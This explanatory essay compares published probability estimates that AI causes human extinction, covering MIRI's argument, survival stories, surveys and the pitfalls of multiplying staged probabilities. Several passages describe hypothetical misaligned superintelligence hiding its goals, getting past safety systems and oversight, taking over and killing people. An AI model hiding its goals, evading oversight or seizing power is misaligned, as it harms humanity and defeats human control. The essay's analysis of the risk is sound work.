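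## How likely is such a catastrophe, and why do estimates differ?

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something nearly as bad, range from under 1% to over 90%. There are no past cases to count, and tests on today's models are a poor guide to much stronger ones, so people usually justify a number by dividing the argument into steps, estimating the probability of each, and multiplying the probabilities, as Gowers did with his three factors.

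### MIRI's chain of claims

In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues set out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as a chain of four claims.

They begin by arguing that AI will not stop at human level. Within a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can also give an AI more computing power by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limits the size of a human brain.

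Next, they argue that such an AI would very likely pursue goals. Long projects keep running into unexpected problems, so a system can finish them only if it keeps finding new ways to reach the same result.

The third claim is that the goals would be wrong. Developers would have to choose a goal that stays safe when a superintelligence pursues it, and get that goal into the network. Bensinger and colleagues consider the second problem more fundamental, because current training shapes behaviour but gives developers no way to check the motives behind it. Similarly, a tiger trained not to attack has learned to link certain actions with certain results, but it still doesn't care whether its trainer lives.

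Finally, they argue that the result would be lethal. They compare a superintelligence to at least a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. It would do about two hundred years of thinking every week, although its experiments would not speed up as much. It could kill people by taking resources, removing possible rivals or overheating the planet.

Bensinger and colleagues conclude that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". MIRI's research leaders put the chance above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. They reject the idea that not knowing a machine's goals makes good and bad outcomes equally likely, just as not knowing whether a lottery ticket will win doesn't give it a 50% chance of winning.

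The lottery comparison is a good answer to someone who says 50%, but a weaker one to someone who thinks training on human writing favours some goals over others. The 90% estimate also requires great confidence in each of the four claims. If each had a probability of 90%, their product would be only 66%. For the product to reach 90%, each would need a probability of a little over 97%.

### Four ways to survive

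Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity could survive. They describe four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** people ban the research that would make it that powerful.
- **Alignment:** very powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
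- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has such a goal.

Each story has its own difficulty. The talent and money going into AI make a technical plateau less likely. A ban needs worldwide agreement, but every country would gain by breaking it. Alignment would have to hold despite competition for resources and people's attempts to control the machines. Oversight relies on weak points, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and would have to keep working as systems grew more capable.

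Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If T, C, A and O stand for the failure of each story in turn, then

P(doom) = P(T) × P(C | T) × P(A | T, C) × P(O | T, C, A).

Someone who gives each of the four stories a 90% chance of success, assuming the earlier ones have failed, gets a P(doom) of 0.01%. At 50% each, P(doom) is 6.25%, and at 10% each it is about 66%. The optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each story's chance of failure, but by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561, on P(doom).

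Cappelen and colleagues think that the difficulties rule out the most optimistic figures and that the risk is at least 5%. Suppose someone is 80% sure that one of the two plateaus will prevent catastrophe. To keep the total risk below 5%, that person must also be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if the plateaus failed. This is a useful challenge to sceptics, who often attack a particular story of disaster without saying which story of survival they rely on.

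The 5% is easy to misread, however, because Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and count a future in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices. Small yearly risks add up to much more over that period than over a decade.

### How one critic reached 2.6%

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used similar reasoning in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book and arrived at a much lower figure. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply by an alignment researcher who shares the book's pessimism, lists the five chances of escape, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have failed. The last column of the table shows what the total would be if that row's escape were impossible and the other chances stayed the same.

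| Possible escape | Chance that it saves us | Total without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary training makes such AI safe enough | 70% | 8.6% |
| Better alignment methods succeed where ordinary training failed | 70% | 8.6% |
| People catch dangerous AI in time, shut it down and ban it | 60% | 6.5% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 3.2% |

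Multiplying the chances that each escape fails gives

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%.

The blogger does not find the 2.6% estimate reassuring. He calls himself a rosy optimist by the standards of people who have studied the subject, but still thinks a misaligned superintelligence is more likely to kill you than a car accident is. The estimate also excludes catastrophes that people cause deliberately using AI, which he considers more likely, at about 8%. If the two risks do not overlap, his total for AI is over 10%.

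### When one failure makes the next more likely

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each one takes the earlier failures into account. Suppose that controlling advanced AI is equally likely to turn out easy or hard, and that each of four safeguards has a 20% chance of failing if it is easy and an 80% chance if it is hard.

Somebody who considers any one safeguard alone will correctly say that it has a 50% chance of failing. Multiplying four of those gives 6.25%. But the chance that all four fail is really

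½ × 0.2⁴ + ½ × 0.8⁴ ≈ 21%.

The answer more than triples because each failure is evidence that control is hard. When all earlier safeguards have failed, the chance of failure rises to 68% for the second, 76% for the third and 79% for the fourth.

The same reasoning applies to the blogger's two alignment steps. If ordinary training failed to make AI safe, the cause might be a deep problem, such as networks that hide their goals, and better methods might well fail too. If those methods then had a 30% chance of success instead of 70%, the total would rise from 2.6% to 6%.

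One safeguard can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. They conclude only that preventing an accident may make a ban less likely, not that people should let accidents happen.

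### Does dividing an argument make it look unlikely?

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this method the "multiple stage fallacy". In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver gave each stage about a 50% chance, which multiplied to roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who had survived the first three stages would have been much stronger than Silver believed, so Silver should have given the later stages much higher probabilities.

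The objection is that people revise their views too little after imagining that a stage has gone one way, and that they overlook other routes to the same result. On this view, people also avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost any event look unlikely.

The blogger replied that he had explicitly assumed each time that the earlier stages had failed. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of finding a detailed story convincing and forgetting that every part of it has to be true. Both points are fair, since the multiplication is sound and refusing to divide an argument into parts can hide how much it assumes.

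His critic answers that it is easier to say "given that the earlier steps failed" than to truly imagine that world. The blogger's list also omits some routes to disaster. A single rogue superintelligent system might hold humanity hostage with a biological weapon even if most others were safe, or people might gradually lose their influence, as Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The critic also gives an example in which dividing an argument into steps makes disaster look more likely. Humanity survives the next hundred years only if it survives each one. If someone who knows nothing about the year 2093 puts the chance of surviving it at 99%, and does the same for every other year, the chance of surviving the century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The remaining 63% chance of doom comes almost entirely from a reluctance to write 99.9%. A sensible check is to do the calculation twice, first listing what has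 to go wrong and then what has to go right. If the two answers are far apart, at least one list contains a carelessly chosen number.

### Surveys and personal estimates

Many of the best-known estimates are not broken down into steps. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Jacob Coxon's warning. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans is "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He considered current risks low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), so his estimate is about systems that nobody has built yet.

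Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists similar numbers from other prominent people. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes less severe than extinction.

These estimates are not very stable. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton suggesting 10% over twenty years as a reasonable number to give governments, and on another occasion putting the existential threat above 50%. Jan Leike, who led an alignment team at OpenAI, once gave a range of 10% to 90%. Axios observes that people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Outsiders hear it as a literal forecast, as they would if an aircraft maker said that one in ten of its next planes would crash.

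Surveys cover more people, but the answers depend on who replies and what they are asked. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The respondents had already decided that the danger was worth devoting their careers to. The question did not specify AI as the cause. It also combined two outcomes, and one respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

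AI researchers generally give lower figures. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys, the median researcher in 2023 gave about a 5% chance of something like human extinction, and 10% when asked one version of the question.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that this approach treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how unsure they are. In mid-2024 the team instead asked more than 4,000 researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use, the most common answer.

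These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because a researcher can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about fraud, which is happening now. The criticism has some merit, since knowing how to train neural networks doesn't make someone an expert on how a civilisation would respond to a hostile superintelligence.

Many researchers have not studied the argument either. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried tended to know the least about such ideas. Learning the argument may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to look for it.

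The table puts some of these figures beside the questions they answer.

| Source of the estimate | Outcome and conditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders | Extinction, without an aggressive policy response | Over 90% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% (median) |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% |
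| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or something similar | 5% (median) |
| Bentham's Bulldog | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | 2.6% |

### What happened to the superforecasters' low figures?

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars, usually over a year or two. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. The median among specialists in the tournament was 3%. Sceptics often cited the lower number because it came from proven forecasters.

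Their record on AI has been poor. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave AI an average 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, while specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

This is a reason to doubt the 0.38% estimate, though it does not show that the true figure is high. Suppose a forecaster gave superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving by 2100, and extinction a 2% chance if it did, for a total of 0.4%. Raising the first number to 90% would bring the total to only 1.8%. To get near 25%, the forecaster would also have to think a superintelligence much more likely to cause extinction.

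### Which disagreements move the number most?

The blogger's estimate depends most on alignment. If both of his alignment steps were certain to fail and his other numbers stayed the same, the estimate would rise from 2.6% to 29%. If instead somebody were certain to build powerful AI, it would rise only to 2.9%.

His critic identifies the disagreement behind those two steps. The blogger thinks that models such as Claude are already aligned and that the risk is that future systems will become misaligned. The critic thinks that no existing model is aligned, and that they look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm when they go wrong. The low cheating rates of the best current models should therefore reassure the blogger much more than the critic.

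MIRI and the blogger give different figures partly because they are answering different questions. MIRI's 90% is conditional on governments not responding aggressively. The blogger gives people a 60% chance of shutting dangerous AI down in time if alignment fails, and without that step his figure is 6.5%. The critic objects to calling the risk low on the grounds that humanity might stop, and cites this as an example of how much is lost when the risk is given as a single number.

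The choice of outcome can matter just as much. If AI has a 20% chance of taking over, and a takeover has a 25% chance of causing extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, then the chance of extinction by that route is 5%. Two people may therefore agree about everything, yet one reports the 20% chance of takeover and the other the 5% chance of extinction. The speed of progress mostly affects estimates with a near deadline, such as Hubinger's ten-year estimate.

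### Why nobody can check the estimates

Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked the way weather forecasts can. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days can check that it rained on about ten of them, but extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be alive afterward to check the forecasts. Humanity's survival so far isn't evidence against MIRI's 90% estimate, because that estimate applies only if somebody builds superintelligence.

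Even after the danger had begun, people would learn very little about the level of risk from years without a catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 0.1%, and you consider them equally likely to be right. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% if the first is right and 99% if the second is. After ten such years, the first forecaster's chance of being right would fall only from 50% to 48%, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of ten.

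Forecasters can build a track record on the earlier steps, such as how fast AI improves, how often agents break rules and how governments respond to incidents. Those who do well on these questions earn some trust when they predict what AI will soon be able to do. But their track record can't show whether they are right about what a superintelligence would do with people once humans could no longer stop it.
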